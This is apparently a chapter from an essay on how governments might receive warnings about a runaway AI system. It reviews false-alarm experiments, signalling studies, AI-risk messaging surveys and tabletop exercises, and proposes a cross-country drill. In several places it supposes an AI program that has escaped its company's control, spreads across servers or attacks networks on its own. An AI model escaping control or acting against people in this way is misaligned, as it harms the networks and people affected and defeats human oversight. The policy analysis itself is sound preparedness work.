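### Salting the roads

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) fully describes the best-known experiment, in which 354 psychology students each managed a company that salted roads for 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Under the cost-loss rule, salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

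A computer advised most of the students whether to salt. LeClerc varied how readily the computer recommended salting, and also gave half of the advised students the probability of frost. He compared the advised students' choices with those of students who had only a temperature forecast. A compliance score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference, and a higher score means students followed it.

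| Computer advised salt when the chance of frost was at least | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed (of 18) | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Even the ideal setting, 20%, gave false alarms on 29 of the 45 nights when it advised salt. A good warning system for a serious danger will often give false alarms, so if two out of three AI alerts to a government were mistaken, that would not show that the sender was careless.

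The nine extra false alarms at the 10% setting made students somewhat less likely to follow the advice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, a press release about the published version, describes the effect as moderate and false alarms as a "subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, found no significant gain from reducing false alarms slightly below the ideal setting. At the 40% setting the advice no longer influenced students at all, probably because they noticed that the computer had missed most of the freezing nights. A government that held back AI alerts until it was certain might lose credibility in the same way.

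Adding the probability helped more than any change in the false-alarm rate. At the 20% setting, it cut the average expected cost of a night's decision from about $1,050 to $991. The lowest possible was $920.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) reports a newer British experiment with similar results. Participants received points and chose how many to spend on protection against extreme weather in each of ten seasons. In one group about 58% of warnings were false, compared with about a quarter in the group with accurate forecasts. People with the unreliable forecasts spent less on protection after a warning, but this effect was much smaller than that of the probability in the forecast. Even people who had seen many false alarms spent more when the stated danger was higher.

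People may be too tolerant of false alarms about rare events. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) let 207 people buy warnings about a random draw that could cost them $20. When the loss was unlikely, most of a poor warning's errors were false alarms, and buyers did not lower their offers enough to account for them. The subjects knew the exact probability of the loss and how often the warning erred, and even the rarest loss was far more likely than 1 in 10,000. But the result is still evidence against the idea that people naturally ignore warnings of improbable events.

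In all these experiments, people receive many warnings and can learn how reliable the source is. Governments would probably receive very few AI alerts, and they would have no earlier ones by which to judge the first. The cry-wolf effect is therefore more of a problem for the third or fourth alert than for the first.

### An instruction or a probability?

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, examined why probabilities help. They had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which each could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. Some students saw the probability of the loss in each round, some saw only advice on whether to pay, some saw both, and some saw neither.

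Plain advice worked better than probabilities when it told players to do what they would have done anyway, but probabilities were better at moving them away from that default. Advice to depart from the default sounded certain, so players lost more faith in it when it proved wrong, which made the cry-wolf effect stronger. Giving players both kept most of the benefit of each, but explaining how the experimenters had worked out the advice added little.

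An emergency alert asks a recipient to shut down servers that it would leave running by default. The plainly worded alert in the earlier example has a request and a deadline but no probability, and these results suggest adding one. The sender could write that it is 90% sure the program is running at both addresses and 60% sure the program can spread further by evening.

In a study published in 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave American national security professionals hypothetical decisions in which the chances were stated in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. A ministry might regard a foreign request to cut off a hospital network as the risky action, so stating the risk as a number could lead it to ask for more data when the sender needs a quick answer.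 Attaching the data to the alert would shorten that delay.

### When the message comes from another government

Students in these experiments had no reason to think the computer was lying, but a ministry that reads a message from a rival has to decide whether the rival is honest. Political scientists have studied this problem through costly signals, which are actions a government would be unlikely to take unless it meant them.

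*The Price of Peace*, a 2020 article by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals were most likely to change the minds of people who needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed opinions further apart. The article attributes this to motivated scepticism, the habit of judging unwelcome evidence more strictly.

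A widening gap does not by itself prove bias, since the worried and sceptical recipients in the earlier example also ended up further apart after weighing the same alert correctly. With or without bias, a sender should not assume that because some governments respond readily to an alert, the same evidence will persuade the rest.

A 2018 article by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon reports an experiment on current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. The legislators read about an international dispute and judged how likely a foreign country was to stand firm. Public threats and military mobilisation both made the country seem more resolute, as theory predicts. But legislators differed considerably in how credible they found these signals, and the differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience.

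All these legislators came from one country, so a national average would have hidden important differences among them. If the same is true of AI alerts, which official reads the message could matter as much as which government the official works for. The study is only a partial guide, because its signals were threats rather than warnings of a shared danger, and judging a rival's determination differs from judging whether an event has happened.

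Admitting that a company in its own country has lost control of an AI system also harms the sender, which should make the warning more credible, though a recipient that already distrusts the sender might still suspect a hidden benefit.

### Messages about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would move Americans to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last.

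The study asked people to choose between messages, so it can only rank them. One theme would have finished last even if every respondent had found all 18 messages persuasive. The study also cannot show why people passed over the extinction theme. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that reminders of death make people defensive and that the danger feels remote from their lives, but respondents could equally have believed the warning and doubted that a petition would help.

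To mobilise citizens, a campaigner has to make them care about AI more than about everything else competing for their time, and a message about jobs may do that. The sender of an alert only has to convince a few officials, whose job is to read such messages, that a report is probably true and worth acting on within hours. Officials can decide that without feeling strongly about AI. The test therefore gives no reason to expect them to disbelieve an alert, though its results are consistent with the earlier advice to describe the servers and leave out the end of humanity.

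*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes closer to measuring belief. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered a question both before and after the hour-long event about how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

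The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven bands. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answers. Opinion changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimates while none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

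This seems to contradict Jervis, who expected people without a concept to be the hardest to persuade. But the newcomers at Harvard had chosen to attend, and they had an hour to absorb the idea and a speaker to answer their questions, which a duty officer would not have. The result suggests that briefing officials before an emergency could change their priors substantially, and that those who know least would change most. However, the audience was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. The survey also had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted.

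### Exercises with officials

In a tabletop exercise, a group works through an imagined crisis while organisers feed them news. These exercises show what officials ask for and argue about, but each group plays only a few times and the organisers choose the scenario.

RAND, an American research organisation, has run a series of "Day After" exercises about advanced AI, in which players act as the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario called Robot Insurgency, they face a large cyberattack and do not know whether a foreign state, a criminal group or AI systems acting on their own are responsible. Their main problem is identifying the attacker, because retaliating against China would be disastrous if a runaway program had caused the attack. They can already see from the damage that an attack has happened. A government that received an alert while its own technicians saw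 nothing unusual would have a harder task, because it would first have to decide whether to believe the alert.

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 experts from government and industry, and it held a larger one that September. The agency used the exercises to write a playbook that lists what companies and agencies should tell one another about an incident. Such a list could help a sender decide which evidence to attach to an alert. But the exercises concerned attacks on AI systems and cooperation among people who were already on the same side, so they did not test whether people would believe a foreign government's warning.

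In *Intelligence Rising*, a game that began among researchers in Cambridge, players act as rival governments and AI companies. Its facilitators ran 43 games over four years and found that good outcomes usually required cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete. Someone who plays China's leaders in a game like this shows what he thinks they believe, which may only be what people in his own country say about them.

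None of these exercises had officials from China, India or an African government receive a warning. Kenya has taken part in joint tests of AI agents with Singapore, Japan, Britain and other members of an international network of AI safety institutes, so some of its specialists have practised judging whether a system is misbehaving. They had no deadline and had direct access to the system.

### The missing test

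No published study has given officials of different countries the same AI alert and compared what they did. Participants in the false-alarm experiments were members of the public or students, and those in the experiments on foreign signals were Americans and Israelis. The exercises tested coordination or strategy. The central claim, that a government which thinks AI catastrophe unlikely would disbelieve an alert, has therefore not been directly tested by experiment.

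Such a test would be cheap. Organisers could ask staff at cyber agencies in, say, New Delhi, Jakarta, Nairobi, Beijing and Brussels what share of such alerts they would expect to be true, then send them the plainly worded one. Half of the teams could see an American sender and half a Chinese one. The organisers would record what evidence each team requested, what it disconnected and when. If low expectations that such alerts are true cause disbelief, the staff's earlier answers should predict which teams leave the servers running. If suspicion of the sender matters more, changing the sender's name should have the larger effect.

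The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety exercises are a precedent for an AI drill. Dozens of countries exchange messages about an imaginary accident, under the notification convention that followed Chernobyl. Participants know the accident is not real, just as players in an AI drill would know that no hospital was about to lose its network. Those players would probably disconnect servers more readily than in an emergency, so a refusal even in a drill would be particularly informative.
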